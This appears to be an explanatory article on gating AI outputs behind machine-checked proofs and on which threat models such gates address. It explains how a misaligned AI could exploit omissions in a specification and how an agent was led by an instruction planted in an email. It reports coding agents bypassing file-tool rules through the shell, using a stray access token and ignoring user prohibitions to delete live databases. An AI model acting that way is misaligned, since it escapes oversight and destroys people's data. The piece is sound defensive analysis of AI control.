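# How the choice of threat model determines the value of proof-gated AI outputs

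## What is a proof-gated AI output?

A proof-gated AI output is an output of an AI system, most often software, that may take effect only after a small trusted program, called the checker, has checked a mathematical proof that the output meets a written specification. This checkpoint is called a proof gate. The specification states in a formal language what the output must or must not do. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science in which people prove that a program behaves as specified rather than only testing it. Researchers who want such mathematical guarantees about AI systems or their outputs call their programme provable safety, or guaranteed safe AI.

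### The procedure

A person states a task in ordinary words and a specification in a formal language. An AI that nobody needs to trust returns an artifact and a proof that the artifact meets the specification. An artifact is any output that can be inspected before use, such as a program, a chip design or a control plan. A gate uses the specification and the artifact to determine which statement needs proving, and a checker checks each step of the proof. If every step follows by the rules of logic, the artifact takes effect. Otherwise it does not, and the AI may try again. The gate determines the statement because an AI that could choose it might return a valid proof of something easier and irrelevant.

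*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this procedure to AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. In its running example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros including fees, may book only hotels rated 7 out of 10 or better, and may send the passport only to the consulate. Each action needs its own proof that these limits will still hold afterwards, whatever the hotel or the bank replies. Within the limits, the agent can spend in any order and change its plans. In a hypothetical session, the agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, and later tries to send the passport to an address planted in an email. The gate blocks both attempts because the statements to prove are false, without detecting the profit motive or the planted instruction.

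### A payments example

Suppose a company keeps its customers' balances in a database and asks an AI for a script that moves a given amount from a payer to a payee. The specification has one clause: for every possible table of balances, and every choice of payer, payee and amount, the sum of all balances after the script has run equals the sum before. The AI returns this:

```
balance[payer] = balance[payer] - amount
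balance[payee] = balance[payee] + amount
```

The proof relies on the fact that replacing one balance with another changes the total by the difference between them. The first line therefore takes a total of T to T − amount, and the second line takes it back to T. This argument covers every table, which testing could never do, and the gate lets the script through.

A second version reads both balances first and writes them afterwards:

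```
p = balance[payer]
q = balance[payee]
balance[payer] = p - amount
balance[payee] = q + amount
```

The script gives the right answer whenever the payer and payee are different people, but it fails when a customer pays into their own account. If a customer with 100 euros transfers 30 to the same account, the script reads the balance as 100 twice, writes 70, then overwrites the 70 with 130, wrongly adding 30 euros. A proof attempt fails at the last line, which is safe only if the payee's balance has not changed since the script read it. Because the script violates the specification, no valid proof exists and the gate rejects it. A tester who tried only transfers between different customers would have approved it.

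The fault in the second script is a specification–implementation gap, a difference between what the specification requires and what the artifact does. A proof closes that gap for all inputs.

Now a third version:

```
balance[payer] = balance[payer] - amount
balance[7]     = balance[7] + amount
```

The first script's proof works here almost word for word, so the gate accepts the script, and every payment lands in account 7, whoever owns it. This harm falls in the world–specification gap, the difference between what the specification requires and what people need in the real world, which a proof does not close. The company can narrow the gap by adding a clause that the payee's balance must rise by the amount and third parties' balances must stay the same. The gate then rejects the third script. Transfers that overdraw the payer, or that the payer never approved, would still pass until somebody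 thought of clauses for those. Clauses about balances also won't stop a payment that a fraudster has talked a customer into making.

Ciliberto and his co-authors give a milder case, a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. Every booking passes, but the trip is useless. They distinguish fidelity from adequacy. Fidelity means that the recorded state correctly describes the world, and it fails if the database shows 100 euros where the bank holds 80. Adequacy, which the third script violates, means that the world is safe whenever the records are faithful and the clauses hold. Adequacy can itself be proved once someone has defined "safe" formally, but the parties must still judge whether that definition matches what they wanted.

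Harm can also come through effects that the formal description leaves out. If the first script ran a little longer on large balances, anyone able to time the transfers could learn which customers are rich. The proof would still be valid, because its model includes balances but not running time. An omitted effect like this, such as timing or heat, is called a side channel. Such omissions are often deliberate. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) modelled a processor without its cache, timing or interrupts, on the grounds that a complete description would be extremely complex and probably hard to trust. But Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by tampering with physical properties of the underlying hardware.

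### Why checking is cheap and finding is hard

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program can check a proof by reading through it once, but to find one it may have to search among candidate strings whose number grows exponentially with their length. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of Metamath, a proof system with a 300-line Python checker that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. The paper adds that finding a proof takes far less work when the prover can split the task in half, because it then searches among 2ⁿ candidates twice instead of 2²ⁿ once.

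Necula and Lee timed both finding and checking proofs for four network programs of 8 to 47 instructions. Their prover, which they called a toy, took roughly 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. Checking a proof took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. A gate can therefore use an AI that nobody trusts, because the AI does the hard work of finding the proof and the gate only has to check it.

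Checking a proof takes little computation relative to the proof's length, but proofs can be very long. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) puts Anthropic's formalisation of that theorem at 13 million lines of Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checkable proofs. No person will read all of that, but a machine can. No general procedure can settle every statement that a specification might give rise to, so a gate will sometimes reject a safe artifact because the AI could not find a proof in time.

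### What people still have to trust

The proof checker is probably the smallest concern. The software newsletter Computer Things rates a checker accepting an incorrect proof as much rarer than every other way in which verified code goes wrong. Trouble tends to start when a gate also trusts something larger, such as a compiler. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits described a bug in a Lean function that cuts pieces out of text. In one extreme case, the function's logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled version returned the whole text. Anyone who accepted compiled results as evidence could therefore prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's kernel, the core that checks proofs, was sound throughout. The supposed proof needed an extra assumption that the compiler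 is correct. Lean lists such assumptions on request, so a gate that refused them would have rejected it.

The proof also doesn't cover whatever lies between the checked text and the running machine. An April 2026 blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes an AI agent's attack on a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that ten other AI agents had written and verified. Over some 105 million runs on machine-generated inputs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs rely on when they execute, and it found a way to crash the part of the library that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. This was a single library and about a day of attacks, but it is telling that both faults lay just outside the area the proofs covered.

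The AI must also be able to act only through the gate. An AI that holds the database password, for example, can change the database without a proof. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) explicitly assumes that there is no such bypass. It verifies the software layer through which an agent acts, and its proof treats the AI as a procedure that might return any action. The proof still depends on trusting the policy, the mapping between modelled events and real ones, the verification tool and its compiler, and a small piece of connecting code, but not the AI model, its training or its prompts.

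### Outputs and weights

Proving something about an output is different from proving something about the neural network that produced it. A network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers (often billions) that training has set, and a claim such as "this model never writes a harmful script" covers every input anyone could give it. Tegmark and Omohundro thought the inner workings of language models were "far too messy" to verify easily. They expected the powerful systems people deploy to be mostly ordinary verified code, with neural networks helping to discover the code and the proofs.

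A proof gate checks an AI's outputs without examining its weights, so each guarantee covers only the output checked. An accepted script is safe relative to its specification, but this does not show that the AI's next script, or what it tells a user in conversation, is safe. The gate therefore has to check every output that matters, and each needs a formal specification, which many outputs lack. The method in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) attaches proofs to AI answers in areas such as tax computation. It does not cover free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs or the correctness of the specification.

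### From proof-carrying code to guaranteed safe AI

The arrangement is about thirty years old and at first had nothing to do with AI. Necula and Lee wanted an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine, to run code from strangers at full speed. The kernel's designers published a safety policy, and the stranger attached a proof to the code. The kernel itself computed the statement to be proved, then checked the proof with about five pages of C. Accepted programs needed no further checks while running, so they ran about ten times faster than the interpreted programs then commonly used for the same job. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) developed more of the theory and explained why, if an attacker changes the code or the proof, either the check fails or the program still obeys the policy. The policies were modest and mostly limited which parts of memory a program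 could access. The proofs were hard to find, and Necula doubted that proving programs safe one by one would scale to software of realistic size.

Tegmark and Omohundro argued that AI would remove this obstacle, and they extended the idea far beyond memory. Under their proposal, DNA synthesisers, drones and the chips that run AI would not operate without a proof of safety. Humans would control the specification with help from AI, though how far an AI may safely write specifications is a separate question. AI could write the code and the proof, but never the checker. They called this the only path to controllable AI, reasoning that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, some way to violate it must exist, and a capable enough adversary may find it. This reasoning is sound for a formal model, but it does not show that the model describes the world accurately.

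Dalrymple et al. (2024) introduced the field's standard architecture, which has three components. The world model describes mathematically how an output affects its surroundings, the specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI system or its output meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof or something weaker, such as an upper bound on the probability of failure. A gatekeeper is a complete system of this kind built around a proof gate, in which the checker makes the final decision to accept an output.

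In the payments example, the world model is just a table of balances and a rule for how each line of a script changes it. Even this small model assumes that nothing else changes the table while the script runs, which could be false. Two transfers of 30 and 20 euros from the same account might start together and both read a balance of 100 before either writes. If one writes 70 and the other then writes 80, the payees receive 50 between them but the account loses only 20, so the total grows by 30 even though the first script's proof is still correct about the model.

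Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to bound the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, that lower bound is about 37 per cent, even if the proof is flawless.

### Five threat models

A threat model describes who or what causes harm, by what route, and with what intent and ability. Safety researchers sort harms this way because different causes call for different remedies. For example, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The remedies can conflict. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise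 the risk that humans will misuse it catastrophically.

Five threat models bear on proof gates, and the payments scripts can illustrate most of them. An accident is harm that neither the AI nor any person intended, such as the money that appears when a customer pays into their own account. Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. For example, it might write the third script on purpose after arranging to control account 7. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. That person may well be an authorised user, who is allowed to give the AI tasks and often to write the specification too. Power concentration means that a person or small group uses AI to gain or keep control without the usual checks, for instance by having a correctly working payments system shut out political opponents. Gradual disempowerment means that people lose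 influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI, each acceptable on its own. It could happen even if every script did exactly what its users wanted.

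## What must be true of a harm for a proof gate to prevent it?

A proof gate prevents a harm only if four conditions hold. The harm must occur through a kind of output that a gate can check. Those outputs must pass through the gate. Whoever writes the specification must want to exclude the harm. And the harm must be visible in a single output, in a form that the specification rules out. The five threat models differ mainly in which of these conditions fail.

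### The four conditions

Suppose the payments company also runs an AI telephone helpline, and the AI frightens a customer into selling her pension investments at a loss. Staff rules forbid this, every call goes through the company's own system, and a single call does the damage. The only thing missing is an output that a gate can check, because a checker needs outputs with a formal meaning and this harm depends on how a listener takes ordinary words. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a rule against harmful advice is hard to formalise because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so the rule would need a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the AI itself believes to be harmful would instead require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

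*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the research programme, concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. It recommends the approach for areas with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that some properties of computer systems suit verification, such as an agent staying inside approved systems and a limit on how much data can leave them. There is a separate dispute about whether anyone can formally specify catastrophic harms at all.

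A gate can't stop a harmful output it never receives, even if it could have detected the problem. Suppose transfers start failing, and an engineer asks the AI for a repair script and runs it directly with the database password. The script has the self-payment bug, which the gate would have caught if the script had passed through it. Moon and Varshney list several such bypasses, including direct calls from Python code, flaws in the operating system and hardware faults. They also warn that a gate protects little if it lets an agent use a general command line, because the agent can do almost anything with one.

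Coverage can also shrink as AI does more work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the work of AI agents as growing in proportion to computing power, while the capacity to verify it grows more slowly because it depends on scarce human attention and on tools that take years to build. A company that checks 700 of its 1,000 scripts has 70 per cent coverage. If its output grows tenfold while its checking capacity triples, it will check 2,100 of 10,000 scripts, or 21 per cent. Checking proofs takes little compute, which should slow this decline, but somebody still has to write or approve the specifications.

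The gate would not stop the company's finance director from using the AI's scripts to skim one cent from every transfer if the director also writes the specification. Every script would go through the gate, and anyone who read the code could see the theft, but the director would leave out the clause protecting third parties' balances, which would have stopped it. Moon and Varshney name three sources of failure in their own system: a faulty proof, which the verification tool catches; an effect that bypasses the gate; and a policy that does not capture what its writers intended. They do not list a policy whose writers intend the harm, though they say elsewhere that the social value of the method depends on the intentions of whoever deploys it.

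A well-meaning author may still omit something, as with the script that sent every payment to account 7. The omission can also be subtler, because a specification can include a safety rule that excludes nothing. Moon and Varshney found an example when they had an AI generate specifications for two agent programs. Their template had no field for one program's sensitive actions. In the run where the AI could see that program's code, it left the nearest field empty, so the safety rule applied to an empty list and was trivially true. The specification passed all three of their quality checks, and the verifier accepted the proof. They made only four runs, too few to show how often this happens.

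Some harms don't show in any single output. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when one large sell order and the reactions of high-frequency trading programs briefly erased almost a trillion dollars from the US stock market. Even if a gate at every trading firm had proved that each order was within that firm's limits, the crash could still have happened. A gate that keeps records can catch some cumulative harms, as the travel agent's contract does when it counts every booking against the 2,000-euro budget, but it can't count outputs that pass through other companies' gates.

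### A formula for the share of risk removed

The four conditions combine into a rough estimate:

f = r × c × w × p

The formula is an illustrative device made up for this discussion, not a published result, and all the numbers put into it below are invented. The letters stand for these shares:

- f is the share of a risk that the gate removes.
- r (route) is the share of the risk that travels through outputs a gate can check.
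- c (coverage) is the share of that risk whose outputs really pass through the gate.
- w (will) is the share of what then remains that the specification's author wants to exclude.
- p (pinpointing) is the share of what then remains that shows in a single output and that the specification rules out.

Each share applies only to the risk left over from the line above it, so the multiplication does not assume that the conditions are independent. "Risk" here means expected harm, not the number of incidents. If a gate stops nine faults that would cost 100 euros each and misses one that costs 10,000, it prevents 90 per cent of the incidents but only about 8 per cent of the harm.

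For accidents, take r = 0.8, c = 0.7, w = 1 and p = 0.9. Out of 100 units of risk, 80 come through code or other checkable outputs, and 56 of those reach the gate. All 56 remain because nobody wants accidents. The specification rules out 90 per cent of them, or about 50 units, so f ≈ 0.5.

For misalignment, the assumed values give 0.6 × 0.7 × 1 × 0.7 ≈ 0.3. The route is narrower because a misaligned AI can also do harm by persuading people. The developer still wants to exclude the harm, but p is lower because the AI may search for gaps in the specification.

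For misuse, take 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.05. Coverage drops because attackers can often choose an AI that has no gate. The value of w drops much further because an attacker who is an authorised user may write the specification, but it stays above zero because a platform may impose clauses that users cannot remove.

The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so effort spent on the others may be wasted. In the misuse example, perfect coverage would raise f only from about 0.05 to 0.1, while giving every specification to someone who wants to prevent misuse would raise f to 0.24. For accidents, w is already 1, and perfect coverage would raise f from 0.5 to 0.72.

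The least certain factor may be r. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people limited the most capable AIs to tasks that can be formally verified. If that fraction is small, people will want to use AI for much work that no gate can check.

### When one factor is close to zero

With power concentration, the problem is w, because the author of the specification wants the harm. Suppose a president orders the payments company to cut off political opponents. The company adds a clause to its specification saying that no transfer from anyone on a list of those opponents may succeed. The AI writes scripts that obey the clause and proves that they do, so the gate lets them through. The gate would even reject a script with a bug that let an opponent buy a train ticket. It fails to prevent the harm even though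 the outputs are checkable, they all pass through the gate, and the harm is plain in each of them.

The value of w depends on who controls the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally set the risk criteria. If a legislature or court really controlled them, w could be well above zero. But anyone who has escaped the usual checks probably controls the specification too.

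In gradual disempowerment, the problem is p, and it remains even if r, c and w all equal 1. Imagine that the payments company lets AI set its fees, then approve its loans, then choose its suppliers, and that other companies do the same. Every decision passes a gate, and every specification is well meant. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society's main systems in this way without an openly hostile AI or a single transformative advance. A clause could require a person to approve each loan, but no single loan is the harm, and the specification for loans does not cover fees, suppliers or other companies.

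| Threat model | Can a gate check the output? (r) | Does the output reach the gate? (c) | Does the specification's author want to exclude the harm? (w) | Does the harm show in one output that the specification rules out? (p) | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Mostly (0.8) | Mostly, except for hurried fixes (0.7) | Yes (1) | Usually (0.9) | 0.5 |
| Misalignment | Partly; the AI can also persuade people (0.6) | Mostly (0.7) | Yes (1) | Often, but the AI may exploit omissions (0.7) | 0.3 |
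| Misuse | Partly (0.6) | About half; attackers can choose an ungated AI (0.5) | Seldom (0.2) | Usually (0.8) | 0.05 |
| Power concentration | Partly | Possibly all | Almost never | Often | Near 0 |
| Gradual disempowerment | Partly | Possibly all | Usually | Almost never | Near 0 |

### What the formula leaves out

A gate can add risk as well as remove it. If the AI's scripts cause expected losses of 100 a year, a gate with f = 0.5 reduces them to 50. But the company may then trust the AI with three times as many payments, which raises expected losses to 150. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a similar conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse, and argue that some approaches could in principle avoid it. A gate may also avoid adding risk, for instance if the company does not expand the AI's duties merely because it has installed one.

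The formula also treats r and c as fixed, but attackers adapt. If half of the attackers whom a gate stops switch to another route and do as much harm there, the misuse figure falls from about 0.05 to 0.025. One such route is stealing the model's weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that a thief can often remove a model's safeguards with a little more training. A thief who runs the model on private computers also doesn't have to install a gate at all. The estimate for accidents is steadier because a gate doesn't cause them to shift to other routes.

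Gates also block some useful work, which can reduce coverage. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no fixed set of rules backed by machine-checkable evidence can approve every safe program while approving no unsafe one. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar limit for automatic guardrails. These limits don't rule out a useful gate, because a gate is allowed to reject some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that the hard cases are adversarial rather than typical. But each needless rejection gives staff a reason to bypass the gate, and bypassing it lowers c.

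Finally, harms interact, so nobody can add up the values of f for different threats. Google DeepMind's paper describes a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help steal its weights. A gate that blocked the AI's attempt might not stop the person's. Chin imagines a longer chain in which a race to develop AI leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. Interactions can also help, since a gate that removes an accidental bug also keeps attackers from exploiting it.

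### How published classifications compare

Researchers often classify AI risks by who intends the harm and how many actors cause it. Intent gives some information about w, and the number of actors gives some about p. Neither gives much information about r or c, which depend on whether the harm occurs through code or conversation and on how an organisation has set up its systems.

Google DeepMind's 2025 division sorts risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. The user does in misuse, the AI does in misalignment, and nobody does in mistakes or structural risks. Mistakes come from a short sequence of outputs, while structural risks build up slowly among many people, organisations and systems. Accidents match mistakes, and gradual disempowerment matches structural risks. For mistakes, DeepMind recommends "shields" that verify each AI action before it takes effect, and cites one that helped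 keep a data centre's cooling within safe limits. A proof gate is a strict kind of shield. DeepMind defines structural risks as harms that changing one system's safety controls would not have prevented. A gate on one system is such a control, so p is near zero by definition.

Power concentration fits this division badly. DeepMind defines misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent, so a developer who seizes power with its own obedient AI is not misusing it. The AI isn't misaligned either, and the harm is neither a mistake nor a structural risk, because somebody intends it. The paper does mention concentrated power under misuse and entrenched dictatorship under structural risks, and it acknowledges that its four areas overlap and leave gaps. This gap is serious for proof gates because it contains the cases where w is lowest.

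*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts harms to society by whether one group of creators was accountable for the AI technology, and whether its members expected a major impact, anticipated harm, intended harm, or acted for a state. Gradual disempowerment falls under "diffusion of responsibility", where no single group is accountable. The paper's example is a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another until people can no longer shut them down. Accidents and misalignment can both fall under "worse than expected". This grouping is consistent with their shared w of 1 but omits the difference in p between a chance fault and an AI looking for omissions.

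Their category of "willful indifference", in which creators knowingly allow harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence, shows that w can be low without malice. A company may leave out a clause only because it would cost the company money. But the questions are about the AI's creators, while w depends on whoever writes the specification, who could be a customer or a regulator.

Chin rates six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions, including intent and the number of agents. Chin classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, and groups authoritarian surveillance using AI with chemical and biological weapons, as intentional harm by a single agent. A proof gate would affect surveillance and these weapons very differently, because a government can often write the specification itself, while a terrorist may have to use a system that someone else has specified.

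## Why are honest mistakes the strongest case for proof gates?

Accidents come closer than any other threat model to meeting all four conditions, with coverage as the main weakness. The specification's author wants to exclude the harm, the AI isn't searching the wording for gaps, and the damage usually comes from one script or command.

Coverage needs some care even when nobody means harm, because an agent that is blocked while doing its task will often try another way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, the product's rules covered its own file tools but not the general command line, so an agent that could not open a file with those tools could still read it from the command line.

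Accidents make up a large part of the recorded harm from AI agents, though two catalogues differ on the share. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and found no attacker in 62 of the 72 cases that caused real-world harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 81 cases in which a generative AI agent acted and somebody suffered real harm, but only 34 were failures without an adversary. Wang and colleagues left out agents with malicious owners, which probably explains part of the gap. Both catalogues count published reports, so neither gives a failure rate. Kumar and colleagues also work for a company that sells security products for agents.

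### Compilers and distributed systems

The best evidence that proofs remove accidental faults comes from research on compilers that predates AI agents. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and if it makes a silent mistake, a correct program gives wrong answers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct meaning. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority's, that compiler had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code.

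One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct. Csmith found six silent errors in CompCert, all in the front end, which no proof covered. One of them made a function return the wrong answer when it compared −1 with a number that was 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. Those bugs did no damage because the next tool in the chain caught the oversized numbers.

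CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing the new version, and it was the only compiler they tested in which they found no wrong-code errors. They never found errors in CompCert's middle stages, where most optimisation happens, though they found them in every other compiler's. Csmith's test programs contained no floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory, so the results don't cover those features.

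In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified research prototypes of a harder kind of software, programs that run on several machines at once and keep their shared data consistent. They read the code and tested it with duplicated and lost packets and disk errors. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. They found none in the verified protocols, despite searching specifically for such bugs for more than eight months.

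One of the specification bugs was in a system called IronFleet, whose specification did not require the server to carry out a repeated request only once. The server did guard against repeats, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the guard by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. In a payments system, that change could charge a customer twice if the network delivered one request twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never understood the property they were proving to include this requirement. Developers often see a world–specification gap in their own work this way.

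IronFleet's tools had a cruder bug. When the program that searched for proofs crashed, the build tool reported success, even for programs that were plainly wrong. A proof gate is less exposed to such faults because its checker requires a proof, and a crash produces none.

Fonseca and colleagues also sorted about 550 known bugs in four unverified distributed systems. Only 12 were in the protocols, while 390 were in single-machine storage and management tools. They warn against comparing bug counts between research prototypes and mature products, but the breakdown does show that a perfect proof of the protocols would have left about 98 per cent of these bugs in place. Proofs very reliably remove the faults they cover, but most faults may lie in parts that nobody has yet thought worth specifying.

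### Would a specification have stopped recent accidents?

Recent accidents with AI agents give a rough idea of p, the share of harms that a specification rules out. An accident counts towards p if somebody could reasonably have written the necessary clause beforehand, though hindsight makes every clause look more obvious than it was.

The easiest case involves an OpenClaw assistant that Wang and colleagues describe. Its user had told it to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any. The assistant lost that instruction when it condensed its working text, and it then deleted more than 200 emails. "Delete no email" is a very simple specification, and a gate would have kept it where the assistant couldn't lose it.

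In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, a customer, although the user had repeatedly forbidden changes. The clause that no row in the live database may change is again obvious, but it is hard to know which commands would break it. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the case offline with software tests that used the live database, so an agent that ran the tests to check its repair would wipe 1,206 records. Current AI models did this in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, all 15 sessions left the records intact.

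Whether a gate would have helped depends on its world model. If running tests is always harmless in that model, the gate lets the command through. If tests can write to whichever database the settings file names, the AI has to prove that the file doesn't name the live one. It can't, because the file does name the live one, so the gate rejects the command and the records survive even though the AI didn't know they were at risk.

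The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live website and a database with years of course records in a similar way. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys server set-ups from a written description. According to Fortune (2026), a set-up mistake on a new laptop meant the software could not correctly tell what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that the agent announced the destroy command and he let it run because the reasoning looked sound. A clause such as "delete only what this session has created" would have blocked the command, provided the gate checked it against the cloud provider's records and not the laptop's faulty description.

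The problem at PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms, was coverage. In April 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database with one call to its cloud provider, Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, which were on the same storage volume. On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains that the agent had found a long-lived access token on disk and used an older interface that deleted data immediately. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. A clause forbidding the deletion would have been easy to write, but Railway would have had to install the gate, because the call would not have passed through one on PocketOS's side.

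In other cases, the clause an author would naturally write does not prevent the mistake. Wang and colleagues rebuilt an incident in which an agent copied placeholders for files kept in iCloud and then deleted the originals. A careful author might require that, before any deletion, a copy exists with the same checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents. The placeholder had the right checksum, so a gate with that clause would have allowed the deletion. Two commercial coding agents made the same mistake in all six runs. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes a developer who told an agent to add code to a live service without touching the existing lines. The agent added a library without checking that it would run there, and the service crashed. A clause protecting the existing lines is easy to write but would not have prevented the crash.

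In four of these six cases, a one-sentence clause would have been enough if the gate had been in the right place and had access to the right facts. A clause can also be too broad. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) reports two agents that deleted tables from live databases with full authority and did no harm, because the tables were scratch copies the developers had made shortly before. A ban on deleting tables would have stopped both agents. A clause based on who created a table, and when, could have allowed both deletions and still saved Grigorev's database.

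### What existing checks on agents verify

The checks that companies ship with their agents are simpler than proof gates. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor, and found three kinds of guardrail:

- Rules on the agent's built-in file tools check which file the agent wants to read or change. They don't apply to commands that the agent runs in the shell, the general command line.
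- Filters compare the text of a shell command with a list of patterns. Five of the six products come with between 10 and about 150 such patterns. They don't check what the command does, so a filter that blocks the usual delete command will miss a line of Python with the same effect.
- Sandboxes limit which files a command can reach, whatever its wording. They don't protect the files inside, and they block enough legitimate work that users often switch them off.

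None of these establishes that an action's effects are acceptable. Yet crude checks do quite well against accidents and ordinary attacks. Wang and colleagues tested defences drawn from the incident reports and the vendors' own fixes, such as allowlists, restricted passwords and spending caps. With these in place, five AI models caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions, or about 4 per cent. Without defences, the same models caused harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions across the whole collection. When the researchers rewrote some of the cases to get past a known defence, harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions, or about 28 per cent. The mix of cases differed, so the comparison is loose, but a check on the form of an action is clearly weaker once somebody is trying to change the form.

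In these experiments, asking a simulated user to confirm each risky action stopped all the harm. The simulated user approved only what the task required, so it was more attentive than Grigorev, or than most people would be after many requests. Confirmation also lowered one model's task completion, from 94 of 234 tasks (40%) with no defence to 7 of 27 (26%).

Another option is to let the agent act and make the action reversible, which is possible for changes to files but not for a leaked password. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, without anyone having to write a full specification first. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes waited for the user to reject them.

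### When testing is enough

Testing is an older alternative to proof, and a serious one when the threat is accidental error. Suppose a script fails on a share q of the inputs it receives in use. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−qn) for small q and falls to 5 per cent when qn is about 3. After n representative trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence, it takes about three thousand clean trials to show a rate below one in a thousand, and about three million to show a rate below one in a million.

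Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of completing its first million without a failure. By the 3/n rule, it would take three million failure-free miles to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

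Three million runs of a short script may take only minutes, far less time than driving three million miles. The payments script, for example, wrongly adds money when customers pay into their own accounts. If one real transfer in 10,000 is of that kind, three million trials drawn from real traffic will include about 300 of them and expose the error. The tester who missed it earlier had chosen the inputs by hand. Testing on real traffic doesn't require a proof, but somebody still has to specify what counts as a failure.

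Testing also improved unverified compilers. Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs generated by Csmith through several versions of the compiler LLVM, and found that version 1.9 produced wrong code at a rate of about 0.2 per cent and version 2.8 at about 0.0002 per cent. LLVM's developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith found, so the second figure may understate the error rate on other programs.

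The weak point of the 3/n rule is that the inputs in use must come from the same source as the inputs in the trials. Suppose a script goes wrong for one amount out of a trillion equally likely amounts. Three million trials would almost certainly miss it, and honest customers would almost never enter it. But somebody who has read the code can enter that amount every time, and for that person the failure rate is 100 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Inputs can also change without malice, as when human drivers get used to self-driving cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

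The conditions that make proof gates work well against accidents also favor methods that take less effort, such as testing. The clearest advantage of a proof over testing is that it holds for inputs an adversary has chosen, and accidents involve no adversary.

### Strongest and most valuable

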